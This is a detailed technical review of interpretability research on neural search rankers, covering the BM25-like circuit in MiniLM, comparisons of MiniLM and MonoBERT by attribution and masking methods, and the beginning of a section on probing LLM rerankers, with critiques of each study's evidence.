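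To test for saturation, the researchers had GPT-4o write five relevant sentences that each began with a pronoun, then replaced the pronouns with the query word one at a time. In most Matching Heads, attention to the word rose sharply with its first occurrence and only slightly after that. To rule out that these heads only detect whether a word is present, the researchers patched them alone in a separate experiment. For most of the heads, the signal kept growing with the number of copies of the word.

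BM25 has the same flattening curve, but so does almost any attention head that looks for copies of a word. A head divides a total weight of 1 among all tokens. Suppose each copy of the query word has a raw weight w before this division, and all other tokens together have a raw weight R. With n copies, the share of attention that goes to the copies is

n × w / (n × w + R) = n / (n + R/w)

This is BM25's TF / (TF + k₁) for a document of average length, with R/w in place of k₁. If R/w = 1.2, one, two and three copies receive 0.45, 0.63 and 0.71 of the attention, and multiplying by 2.2 gives BM25's values of 1, 1.375 and 1.571. Because attention itself produces this saturation, we should expect it in any transformer ranker that matches repeated words. Finding it in a second model would therefore be weak evidence that the two models learned the same way of ranking.

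The evidence on document length is contradictory. By the formula above, irrelevant words should increase R and lower the share of attention that goes to matches, much as length lowers a BM25 score. The authors tested this by appending up to five irrelevant sentences. According to the main text of the final version, attention fell, but according to the appendix, it rose for both matching and non-matching document words, while the relevance score fell. The first version reports only the rise, so the sentence in the main text is probably a mistake. The authors also normalised the attention sums without explaining how, which may be why the result differs from the formula's prediction.

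They attribute the rise to attention mixing several signals, which the model later disentangles. That is possible, but the Matching Heads do not correct for document length as b does in BM25, so the correction would have to happen in a part of the model that the paper does not identify.

### From the query words to [CLS]

The next two heads, 8.10 and 9.11, spread the matching signal across the query. In both, all query tokens attend mainly to the one or two rarest query words, so the positions of "where" and "is" pick up part of the signal for "Wellesley". Attention correlates with IDF at 0.781 in head 8.10 and 0.829 in head 9.11. The authors call these the Query Contextualization Heads and acknowledge that BM25 has no such step, since it scores each query word separately.

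Four "Relevance Scoring Heads" then carry the signal to [CLS]. Head 10.1 attends mostly to the rarest query words, heads 10.4 and 10.7 to fairly rare ones, and head 10.10, according to the paper, to common ones. The correlation between attention and IDF averages 0.67 across the four heads. The paper's first version lists the values as 0.878, 0.780, 0.798 and 0.206. A head that favoured common words should have a negative correlation, so head 10.10 seems to have little preference either way.

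This step could perform BM25's multiplication. If the attention weights follow IDF and the information is soft-TF, the head computes a sum of IDF × TF. Even then, it would differ from BM25 because attention weights must sum to 1, so adding a rare word to the query takes weight away from the other words. In BM25, a word's IDF does not depend on the rest of the query.

The four heads were identified by path patching on 2,000 random document pairs, some with an added query word and some with an added related word. In the main text, the cut-off is the "top 30% of causal importance", while in a figure caption it is raising the ranking score by more than 30%. The caption is more plausible, since 30% of the model's 144 heads would be 43, not four. Either way, the circuit includes only the heads that contribute most.

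Across heads, the patching effects for exact and related words correlated at 0.99 (0.9996 in the first version). For the components that feed the Relevance Scoring Heads, the average correlation was 0.83. These correlations suggest that the model processes exact and semantic matches through much the same components, although an exact match changed the score more. The 0.99 is weaker evidence if most heads have effects near zero, because a few large values can then produce a correlation close to 1.

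All these experiments started from the query-document pairs of the original TAS-B study, so the evidence for the MiniLM circuit comes from queries chosen for how a different ranker behaved on them.

### IDF in the embedding matrix

MiniLM reads one query and one document at a time, so it cannot count how many documents contain a word. Any knowledge of IDF has to be in its weights. Lu and colleagues looked for it in the embedding matrix, W, which has one row for each of 30,522 vocabulary entries. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest:

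W = σ₀u₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a column with one number per vocabulary entry, each v is a direction in the embedding space, and each σ is a strength. The embedding of a token t therefore contains the piece σ₀ × u₀(t) × v₀, where u₀(t) is the token's number in the column u₀ (U₀ in the paper).

These numbers correlate at −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in MS MARCO. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both u₀ and v₀ leaves their product unchanged. U₀ accounts for about half of the variance in IDF (0.7136² = 0.51). Earlier correlational work found IDF in BERT's embeddings, so this direction in MiniLM may come partly from language pretraining rather than from training for ranking.

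To test whether the model uses U₀, the researchers edited it. They used the query "computer science department number" and two documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science", and multiplied the U₀ entry for "computer" by factors of up to 40. U₀ is negatively correlated with IDF, so a negative factor raises the word's IDF. For example, scaling an entry of 0.16 by −10 gives −1.6. Raising the IDF of "computer" increased the score of the document that repeated it, and by more than the score of the other document. Lowering it had the opposite effect, apart from small reversals at some scales. The final version of the paper also shows that head 10.1 gives the edited word more attention when its IDF goes up and less when it goes down.

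This is causal evidence that the direction influences scores as an IDF weight would, but weaker evidence that the influence takes the proposed route. The edit changes the word's embedding everywhere, including in the document, so the score may rise because the words match more strongly, not because the match is given more weight. Showing that the effect passes through head 10.1 would require repeating the edit with that head's attention held fixed. The large factors also produce embeddings unlike any that occurred in training.

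The same doubt applies to one of the new applications. The researchers inserted obscene words into documents and collected 17,537 cases in which the insertion significantly raised the score. Lowering the inserted word's IDF put the altered document below the original in about 80% of these cases. With a factor of −1200, ranking quality fell by only 1.39%. This neutralises the word well, but so large a factor may simply stop the Matching Heads from detecting the word, which would also remove its effect.

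### The linear approximation

To test the whole proposal, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's score from the parts they had found. With the coefficients written out, it is

score(q, d) ≈ c + Σᵢ [aᵢ × IDF(qᵢ) + bᵢ × MS(qᵢ, d) + gᵢ × IDF(qᵢ) × MS(qᵢ, d)]

The sum runs over the query tokens qᵢ, and IDF(qᵢ) stands for −U₀(qᵢ). MS is the Matching Score, a weighted sum, over the 13 Matching Heads, of the attention from qᵢ to all document tokens. The last product corresponds to IDF × TF in BM25.

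This example again uses the query "Where is Wellesley" and compares document A, "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts", with document B, "Amherst is a college in Massachusetts". The IDF values below come from the paper's illustration, but the Matching Scores are invented. Setting every g to 1 and all other coefficients to 0 keeps the sum short.

| Query word | IDF | MS in A | IDF × MS in A | MS in B | IDF × MS in B |
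|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Wellesley | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.621 | 0.30 | 0.207 |
| Sum | | 1.90 | 0.649 | 1.30 | 0.235 |

Document A ranks higher because it contains the rare word. Document B's score still rises somewhat for "Wellesley" because it contains the related words "college" and "Massachusetts", whereas BM25 would score it only for "is".

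On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.8157 with MiniLM's scores on held-out data (Vast and colleagues cite this result as 0.80). BM25 with tuned constants (k₁ = 0.5 and b = 0.9) reached 0.42. The regression accounts for about 67% of the variance in MiniLM's scores, and BM25 accounts for about 18%.

The paper repeats the test on 12 collections from BEIR, a benchmark covering many subjects and kinds of search. It uses BM25's top ten documents for each query and fits a separate regression for each query length. The table gives the mean results. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the documents, and NDCG@10 measures ranking quality from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top positions.

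| Ranker | Pearson correlation with MiniLM | Spearman correlation with MiniLM | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.830 | 0.663 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.527 |
| Random features | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.350 |
| MiniLM itself | – | – | 0.510 |

The linear model follows MiniLM's scores much more closely than BM25 does, but the comparison is uneven. BM25 has two constants to tune. If the regression gives each query position its own weights, as the paper's worked example suggests, a five-token query needs 27 coefficients per token (one for IDF, 13 for the heads and 13 for the products), or 135 in all. The regression also uses attention values from inside the model it is predicting. The random features show only that the regression isn't fitting noise. Attention sums from 13 other heads would have been a more informative baseline.

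Part of the Pearson correlation may have nothing to do with ranking. The term aᵢ × IDF(qᵢ) is the same for every document of a query, so it cannot change their order, but it can help predict which queries have higher scores overall. The paper doesn't say whether each query's documents were all kept in either the training or the test set. If they weren't, the regression could partly learn each query's typical score. The Spearman correlation avoids this problem because it compares document orders, and it is noticeably lower, at 0.663.

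The authors also report that the linear model reaches 88.4% of MiniLM's NDCG@10. By the same ratio, BM25 reaches 103%, and even random features reach 69% because every method reorders the same ten documents. Similar ranking quality is therefore poor evidence of a similar mechanism. The BEIR results show that the same features remain useful on other collections, but not that a single formula carries over from MS MARCO, because the authors refitted the coefficients.

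### Is it BM25?

Lu and colleagues present the regression as a validation of what the Relevance Scoring Heads compute, but it uses no values from those heads or from heads 8.10 and 9.11. It predicts the final score directly from the Matching Heads and the embeddings. A good fit shows that these inputs carry much of the information in the score, but the model could combine them in many different ways.

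The equation includes IDF and soft-TF separately as well as their product, so it does not show whether the model multiplies them. In the Wellesley example, summing the Matching Scores without IDF also puts A first, by 1.90 to 1.30. The authors do not report the coefficients or the fit without the product term, either of which would help settle the question.

The paper does test whether soft-TF and IDF are separate. If the Matching Heads already gave rare words more weight, soft-TF would contain IDF, and the comparison with BM25 would not hold. The correlation between U₀ and the Matching Scores is only 0.143 on average, which supports separation. In a second test, patching from the Matching Heads into the query vectors of the Relevance Scoring Heads barely changed the score. This is less convincing, because a head's attention depends on comparing a query vector at the attending position, here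 [CLS], with a key vector at every other position. Information about the rarity of "Wellesley" would most naturally enter through the key at "Wellesley", which this test did not patch.

Another problem is that the data came from BM25's own axioms. When pairs differ by one matching word, path patching would probably find components that respond to matching words in any competent ranker. For the query "Where is Wellesley", "Wellesley is in Massachusetts" is a better answer than "Wellesley is in trouble", but none of the diagnostic pairs tests whether the model recognises a place as the answer to "where".

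The paper partly concedes this, noting that the model may also use signals outside the study, and may implement other term-matching formulas based on similar principles, such as TF-IDF, which multiplies the two quantities without BM25's adjustments. It suggests that non-linear computation, undiscovered heads, feed-forward blocks and world knowledge from pretraining may explain the part of the score that the regression misses. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks is a serious omission, since Vast and colleagues later found important neurons in those blocks in the same model.

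They also address earlier studies in which BERT rankers violated most retrieval axioms, which would be odd for a model that computes BM25. They argue that those studies tested each axiom alone, whereas the model combines several principles, so researchers should test axioms in combination. This is reasonable, but it makes the BM25 claim harder to refute, because violating any one axiom no longer counts against it.

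There is good evidence that MiniLM uses a small set of heads to match query words to identical and similar document words, and fairly good evidence that a direction related to IDF affects how much those matches count. There is less evidence for the features that distinguish BM25 from simpler formulas, because attention produces saturation anyway and nobody has located the length correction. "IDF-weighted soft matching" would be a safer description than BM25. Even the weighting needs a more direct test. One could change a word's U₀ entry in small steps within its natural range and, at each step, measure how much adding one more copy of the word to the document raises the score. If the model multiplies matches by IDF, this gain should grow in proportion to the word's IDF, and if it adds the two, the gain should stay the same.

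## Do cross-encoders of different sizes use the same mechanism?

The BM25-like circuit was found in one trained model, MiniLM, and might be peculiar to it. Vast and colleagues compared the same MiniLM checkpoint with two larger cross-encoders on ten test collections. They conclude that all three models go through the same broad stages but build the final score differently. They did not rely on path patching, so their MiniLM results also offer a separate check on the circuit.

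### Earlier accounts of BERT rankers

Researchers began studying the internals of cross-encoders soon after BERT was applied to search. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (Qiao, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) reported that BERT gives more weight to semantic matches between words that paraphrase each other. Much of the later work examined MonoBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query.

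Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, proposed that MonoBERT first puts the words of each text into context, then picks up signals from interactions between query and document, and finally combines them into a prediction. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises their finding that interactions are unimportant in the initial layers but that the model uses them heavily in the later ones. Zhan and colleagues also found that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation attract much of the attention in most layers but carry little information about relevance.

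*How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studied MonoBERT by restricting how much information could pass through it. According to Vast and colleagues, it found that the model captures semantic relationships as well as word matches, and that [CLS] starts to gather relevance information only in the very last layers. All of this work was on one model, and nobody had checked whether the stages also occur in others.

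### Three models and ten collections

| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 144 | 384 |
| Parameters | 33 million | 110 million | 340 million |
| Pretraining | Imitating the attention patterns of a teacher model | Predicting hidden words and whether two sentences are consecutive | Same as MonoBERT-base |
| Loss in fine-tuning | Undocumented | InfoNCE | Binary cross-entropy |

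MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large all learned to rank from MS MARCO. Binary cross-entropy treats each query-passage pair as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas InfoNCE trains the model to rank one relevant passage above several irrelevant ones (seven here). Vast and colleagues trained MonoBERT-base themselves as a control because it has as many layers as MiniLM and the same pretraining as MonoBERT-large.

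The in-domain data are the TREC Deep Learning test sets of 2019 to 2022, which add human judgments to MS MARCO passages and together contain 226 queries. The six out-of-domain collections are FiQA (finance), Natural Questions (general questions), TREC-Covid, NFCorpus and BioASQ (all biomedical), and Robust04 (news). When the models reorder BM25's top 100 passages, MiniLM averages an NDCG@10 of 0.53 and each MonoBERT averages 0.52, compared with 0.41 for BM25. Any difference in mechanism is therefore unlikely to reflect a large difference in ranking quality.

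### Neuron Integrated Gradients

Patching every component of three models on ten collections would take too much computation, so Vast and colleagues used a cheaper method, Neuron Integrated Gradients (NIG). It starts from a baseline input in which padding tokens replace text, then moves in small steps towards the embeddings of the real input. At each step it multiplies the change in a neuron by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron, and it adds up the products:

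NIG(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂y) × (dy/dt) dt

Here y is the neuron's activation, P is the predicted probability of relevance, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where each unit of activation adds 0.1 to P, and from 1 to 2 in the second half, where each unit adds 0.3. Its score is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A neuron scores 0 if its activation changes only where that change has no effect on P.

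Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) had already applied NIG to MonoBERT-large in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, scoring neurons separately for relevant and non-relevant passages. The top neurons for the two labels hardly overlapped, which the researchers interpreted as two independent sets of neurons. Part of this separation may come from the method. A neuron that always pushes towards "relevant" raises that label's probability and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it can't have a high positive score for both.

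They then set the top neurons to zero. Removing the top 1% for non-relevant MS MARCO passages lowered NDCG@10 on MS MARCO by 52%, and removing the top 1% for relevant passages lowered it by 9%. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0.1%, so NIG clearly finds neurons that affect ranking. Removing only the neurons in the top 1% for every dataset lowered it by 12% for the non-relevant label and 4% for the relevant one. These shared sets are smaller, so removing them should have less effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that a common core of neurons accounts for most of the ranking performance.

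For the 2026 study, Vast and colleagues scored triplets of a query, a relevant passage and a non-relevant one. In the formula, they replaced P with σ(z₊ − z₋), where z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the two passages and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. If the passages have logits of 3 and 1, for example, σ(2) is 0.88. A neuron scores highly if it helps to separate the passages, which is closer to a ranker's task. They also restricted the analysis to attention weights and feed-forward neurons, because the individual entries of other activations may have no meaning of their own.

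This produces one list of scores per dataset, and the lists were combined in two ways. Fusion averages each neuron's scores over the datasets and takes the top 1% of the averages. Intersection keeps only the neurons in the top 1% for every dataset. A neuron that scores extremely high on five datasets and poorly on the sixth can enter the fusion but not the intersection.

### Do the same neurons matter in other domains?

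In MiniLM, fusion and intersection selected similar numbers of neurons over the six out-of-domain collections, so largely the same neurons were important in finance, medicine and news. The intersection was nearly empty in both MonoBERT models. Vast and colleagues conclude that MiniLM has learned a more consistent mechanism. Noise from small samples probably does not explain the whole contrast, because the important routes for information were stable in all three models across the four TREC sets. MonoBERT may still rank finance and news by the same method. If it has many near-duplicate neurons, small changes in score can decide which of them make the top 1%. Vast and colleagues suspect that MonoBERT has more parameters than it needs and has learned several ways of doing the same thing.

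They also claim that predictions outside the training domain rely on additional neurons. Their evidence is that the neurons shared by all ten collections are a subset of those shared by the out-of-domain collections. But this is true of any model, since including another collection in an intersection can never add neurons to it. To show that MS MARCO is special, they would have to leave out some other collection instead and find that fewer neurons return to the intersection.

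The 2024 study has somewhat better evidence for this claim, from comparing datasets in pairs. Two out-of-domain collections shared more top neurons with each other than either did with MS MARCO, but the pattern was clear only after Vast and colleagues excluded NFCorpus and Robust04. The newer study extends the claim to MonoBERT-base and finds that it holds much less strongly in MiniLM.

### Masks on the flow of information

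NIG scores each component but does not show what the component does. To trace the flow of information, Vast and colleagues divided the input into five parts: [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the document and the last [SEP]. Each part can receive information from itself and the other four, so information can flow in 25 possible directions in every attention head.

They then learned a mask for each head, with one number per direction that sets how far it stays open. The training loss combines the squared difference between the scores with and without the masks and a penalty for every direction that stays open, so minimising it closes the directions the model can do without. Jiang and colleagues had earlier applied this information-bottleneck idea to hidden activations instead of attention weights. The final masks leave open about 9% of the directions in MiniLM (roughly 320 out of 3,600),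 15% in MonoBERT-base and 21% in MonoBERT-large.

| NDCG@10 without → with masks | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.71 → 0.70 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2022 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| TREC-Covid | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
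| BioASQ | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.45 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the authors infer that the masks do no harm. That inference is slightly too strong, since MiniLM lost 0.02 or 0.03 on each of the four TREC sets and some of those sets have few queries. Still, a model that keeps nearly all its ranking quality with a tenth of its attention directions must pass most of the information it needs through them. The masks also transfer well to other domains, although the authors trained them only on MS MARCO.

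### The three stages

NIG and the masks agree on a sequence that all three models follow.

1. In the early and middle layers, query and document tokens exchange information with each other, and at the same time each text builds up its own context.
2. In later layers, information flows mainly into the query tokens. In MiniLM this happens at layers 8 and 9, and in MonoBERT-base at layers 9 and 10.
3. In the last few layers it moves to [CLS], mostly from the query in MiniLM and from both query and document in the MonoBERT models.

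This confirms the broad order of steps that Zhan and colleagues proposed but contradicts their first step, in which the query and document do not yet interact. They also stressed transfers from document to query and questioned those from query to document, whereas the new study finds both important.

To test the sequence more directly, Vast and colleagues blocked chosen directions of attention in every layer from the first up to a given layer, then reranked BM25's results. When they blocked all attention within and between the query and document throughout the network, ranking quality on the TREC sets fell to random. When they stopped only the document's tokens from attending to each other, quality began to fall once the block reached around layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and it never fell to random. Much of the ranking quality therefore remains without a contextualised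 document, perhaps because some document information still passes through the query tokens.

Blocking [CLS] from receiving any information had little effect until the block reached the last few layers, which supports Jiang and colleagues' finding that [CLS] collects relevance information late. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need earlier layers to pass information to [CLS], since later layers can still pass all of it, but earlier layers may normally pass some too.

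The group also tested the account by designing MICE, a cross-encoder that keeps only the interactions these stages require. They report much lower latency and better results outside the training domain. This shows that the three stages can be enough for good ranking when a model is trained with them, but not that the original models use nothing else.

### From identical words to related ones

Vast and colleagues looked for the heads that match queries with documents by comparing attention on three kinds of passage: relevant passages, "hard negatives" (irrelevant passages that BM25 retrieves), and "easy negatives" (irrelevant passages drawn at random). For each query token, they took the highest attention weight that a head gives to any document token, then averaged these weights over the query. They did the same from document to query. A head whose average is much higher for relevant passages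 is a candidate for detecting matches.

They also measured entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more widely. It is 0 if all the weight is on one token and ln 8, or about 2.08, if the weight is spread evenly over eight tokens. Finally, they measured what share of the attention from one text to the other goes to an identical token.

Every model has heads that concentrate on a few tokens when the passage is relevant. Some of these heads put the extra attention on copies of the same word (4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM, 3.0 and 4.3 in MonoBERT-base, and 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large). Others put it on different words (for example, 9.2 in MiniLM, 8.2 and 9.9 in MonoBERT-base, and 15.9 and 17.9 in MonoBERT-large). The second kind generally appears in later layers, and the pattern is similar in and out of domain. The paper describes this as a shift from exact to semantic matching,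 which makes sense because a model needs context before it can compare meanings. But the test for "semantic" matching only checks that the two tokens differ, not whether they are related in meaning.

A relevant passage usually shares words with the query and a random one usually doesn't, so in a comparison between them, a head that only links equal words would appear to detect relevance. Hard negatives are a better test because they also share words with the query. When they replaced the random passages, the contrasts shrank in all three models, and heads 11.13 and 15.13 of MonoBERT-large no longer stood out. These heads may match words while another part of the model computes relevance, which is a simpler explanation than Vast and colleagues' view that the heads respond to lexical similarity by mistake.

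In an appendix, they ask what makes a head match tokens. Before the softmax, the attention that query token i gives to document token j is eᵢᵀWeⱼ, where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two token vectors and the matrix W belongs to the head. They split each vector into the average for its side (q̄ for queries, d̄ for documents), the word's own content (xᵢ or yⱼ) and a remainder. This gives

eᵢᵀWeⱼ = q̄ᵀWd̄ + xᵢᵀWyⱼ + ε

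where ε collects the other terms. The first term is a general tendency to look across from query to document, and the next one rewards particular pairs of words. A matching head should have a high value for the first, and its W should give high scores to similar vectors.

The sum Σ σₖ(uₖ · vₖ), computed from the singular value decomposition of W, measures how much similarity between two vectors raises the score W gives them. It equals the trace of W (the sum of its diagonal entries), so it measures how strongly a vector matches a copy of itself, averaged over all directions. The sum is high for most of the previously identified heads, but not all.

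Their measure of the tendency to look across is less convincing. They check whether q̄ᵀWd̄ is greater than d̄ᵀWd̄, which compares how strongly query tokens and document tokens attend to the document. But the softmax divides each query token's attention between the query and the document, so whether the token looks across depends on how q̄ᵀWd̄ compares with q̄ᵀWq̄.

### The same model by two methods

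This study and the circuit study both analysed MiniLM, so their lists of heads can be compared directly. The table lists the ten heads with the highest NIG scores, averaged over all datasets.

| NIG rank | Head | A Matching Head in the circuit? | Distinct attention pattern for matches? | Do the masks keep a query-document direction open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
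| 3 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 5.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 6.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | 5.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 3.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | 2.10 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | 7.1 | No | No | No |

Lu and colleagues classified 13 of the model's 144 heads as Matching Heads. NIG's top ten heads include eight of them, while ten heads drawn at random would include about one (10 × 13 / 144 = 0.9). The two studies share no authors and used different data. Lu and colleagues added words to documents for 100 selected queries, while Vast and colleagues used ordinary passages from ten collections. This is strong evidence that the early matching heads are important in MiniLM and are not just a product of the artificial documents.

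The later half of the circuit gets no such support. Heads 8.10 and 9.11, which spread the signal over the query, and heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, which carry it to [CLS], are all missing from the top ten. The methods may explain this. Path patching from the score favours heads that write directly to [CLS]. NIG here scores a head's attention weights, and if a late head attends to rare query words regardless of the passage, its weights will differ little between the two passages of a triplet. The missing heads may still be important, but nobody has confirmed them by a second method. Their proposed role does fit the three-stage account, in which information also passes through the query tokens on its way to [CLS].

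Head 9.2, which is not on Lu and colleagues' list, attends to non-identical words when a passage is relevant. It may compare words in context, which their test words were unlikely to reveal. Patching the head with word pairs whose similarity depends on context would test this.

No circuit is available for comparison in the larger models. Four of the top ten heads in MonoBERT-base and five in MonoBERT-large have a distinct attention pattern between query and document, compared with six in MiniLM.

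### Where the relevance signal forms

The models differ most in how they build the final score at [CLS]. MiniLM moves important information into [CLS] within one or two layers according to NIG, or three according to the masks. MonoBERT-large takes many more layers, and MonoBERT-base also takes more than MiniLM. In MonoBERT-large's last layer, NIG assigns importance to [CLS] attending to itself, which may mean the model is still processing the information collected there.

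Vast and colleagues also applied each model's own final classifier to the [CLS] vector at every layer. The predictions for relevant and irrelevant passages stay nearly identical up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but they separate at about layer 3 in MonoBERT-base. However, blocking [CLS] before the last few layers did MonoBERT-base little harm, so the model evidently doesn't need the early signal that can be read there.

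They then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups of vectors, and classified passages as relevant, hard negative or easy negative by their position along those directions. They call these directions, where they exist, a relevance subspace. In MiniLM, accuracy rose layer by layer at [CLS], the query tokens and the document tokens. In both MonoBERT models, accuracy from the full token vectors rose steadily only at [CLS]. However, the feed-forward outputs also became more informative at the query tokens in both models, and at the document tokens in MonoBERT-base.

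Vast and colleagues conclude that MiniLM refines relevance signals at the query and document tokens and then sends the result to [CLS], that MonoBERT-large collects raw signals at [CLS] and refines them there, and that MonoBERT-base does some of both. Their measurements fit this description, but discriminant analysis is a form of probing, so it cannot show where the model computes relevance. The sample also included only passages that the model had classified correctly, and the paper describes no held-out set, so the reported accuracies may be too high. A stronger test would be to change the vectors along the directions found by the analysis and measure the change in the score.

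They cite Lu and colleagues' regression to support their reading of MiniLM. They say the regression combines signals stored in the query tokens, but its inputs came from the Matching Heads and the embedding matrix, so it cannot show where the refinement takes place.

### Relevance or non-relevance?

MiniLM may detect signs that a passage is not relevant, and predict relevance when it detects none. This claim arose from a puzzling result in the blocking experiments, where MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking performance even when Vast and colleagues prevented [CLS] from receiving information from any other token in any layer.

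The likely cause is an information leak, which the authors acknowledge. They set the blocked attention weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others. If [CLS] gave 0.3 of its attention to itself and 0.7 to the text, blocking the text leaves the 0.3, which still depends on the text because a passage that attracted more attention would have left less.

They followed this up with one query and one unrelated document, blocking all attention except that of [CLS] to itself and raising that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (a correlation of 0.92). The correlation was 0.73 in MonoBERT-base, where the probability did not rise steadily, and 0.14 in MonoBERT-large. They also found that MiniLM heads 3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 attend more between the query and the passage when the passage is not relevant.

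This is thin evidence for such a general claim. The experiment used a single pair, and a network with nearly all its attention removed is far from its normal state. None of the four heads is among MiniLM's top ten by NIG or in the BM25-like circuit. In MonoBERT-base, however, heads 10.3 and 9.11 behave in a similar way from document to query and are both in the top ten, which is evidence against the behaviour being specific to MiniLM. Disabling MiniLM's Matching Heads also made its scores collapse, so the model depends on evidence of matches. The two findings are compatible if later heads react to missing matches. In that case, disabling 3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 should raise the scores of irrelevant passages, but nobody has tested this.

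A second version of MiniLM, trained with harder negatives, behaved differently again. When only [CLS]'s attention to itself was left, the model predicted "relevant" regardless of the weight. So the same architecture can show a different pattern when its training examples change.

### How far to trust the attributions

Vast and colleagues raise doubts about NIG themselves. In both MonoBERT models, it marked transfers to [SEP] as important but not the feed-forward neurons at [SEP], which would be odd if the model stored useful information there. They suggest that [SEP] acts as an attention sink. Because a head's weights must sum to 1, attending to [SEP] reduces the attention paid elsewhere, and NIG can count that as a contribution. A high score for a transfer therefore doesn't show that information moved between those tokens. They also have no explanation for neurons with strongly negative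 scores, and they did not repeat the 2024 removal tests on the new lists.

The choice of baseline is another weak point. A baseline should give "relevant" and "non-relevant" equal probabilities, so the 2024 study measured the gap between the two on 1,000 inputs. The gap was 1 for the original inputs, 0.67 after replacing all embeddings with zeros, and 0.21 after replacing all tokens with padding. Padding only the query left it at 1. With a different baseline, Vast and colleagues found that the peak of important neurons in the middle layers grew and the one in the last two layers shrank, though their conclusions held. The newer study pads the part of the input under examination and does not report how neutral the resulting baseline is. Using triplets should help, because the score difference starts at zero if both baselines receive the same score.

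Vast and colleagues trained the masks with the same settings for every model and chose the cut-off for an "open" direction by hand, at 0.95 for MiniLM, 0.97 for MonoBERT-base and 0.99 for MonoBERT-large. They had trouble making MonoBERT-large's masks sparse without losing quality, so its less tidy results may reflect the fitting as much as the model. For this reason, they rely on agreement between methods. The three stages are better supported than the finer differences because NIG, the masks and the blocking experiments all support them.

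### Is size the reason?

The paper suggests that building the relevance signal at [CLS] alone takes many layers, so 12-layer models also use other tokens. MonoBERT-base partly fits this explanation, since it has as many layers as MiniLM and also develops signals at the query and document tokens. The paper attributes MiniLM's consistency across domains to its pretraining, because imitating a teacher's attention may have given it cleaner patterns. It also suggests that MonoBERT-large relies on [CLS] because BERT's pretraining already used that token to judge whether two sentences were consecutive. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain why MonoBERT-base, with the same pretraining, relies on [CLS] less.

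The design cannot separate these explanations. MonoBERT-base matches MiniLM in depth but has twice its width, and as far as the documentation shows, no two of the three models had the same fine-tuning loss. The authors attribute the weakness of MonoBERT-large's matching heads against hard negatives to its simpler loss rather than its size. The main comparison also uses only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. Training MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large with the same loss and negatives, from several random starts, would show how much of the difference at [CLS] is due to size.

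## Do rerankers built on large language models encode the same features?

Rerankers built on large language models (LLMs) usually have several billion parameters, far more than the cross-encoders compared so far. Developers can fine-tune or prompt an LLM to rank documents, or read a ranking directly from its attention weights. The MiniLM study traced a full circuit from the input to the score, but none of the main studies of LLM rerankers has done so. Their evidence comes from probes, undoing parts of the fine-tuning, activation patching and attention.

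### Probing for hand-made features

In *Probing Ranking LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan tested whether fine-tuned rerankers encode the features that engineers used to design by hand. They took 19 features from MSLR, a standard dataset for training older ranking systems. Most are the sum, minimum, maximum, mean or variance of the query words' counts in a passage. The counts can be raw (TF), divided by passage length (TF/L) or multiplied by IDF.

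Suppose a query has four words with IDF values of 1, 3, 2 and 2, which occur 1, 2, 1 and 0 times in a 50-word passage. The table lists some of the features for this example and the result for RankLlama2-7b, the reranker that Chowdhury and colleagues studied most closely.

| Feature | Value in the example | Result in RankLlama2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Number of query words covered | 3 | Found |
| Ratio of query words covered | 0.75 | Found |
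| Mean of TF/L | 0.02 | Found |
| Variance of TF × IDF | 5.19 | Found |
| Sum of TF/L | 0.08 | Not found |
| Maximum of TF/L | 0.04 | Not found |
| BM25 (k₁ = 1.2, average length) | 7.13 | Not found |

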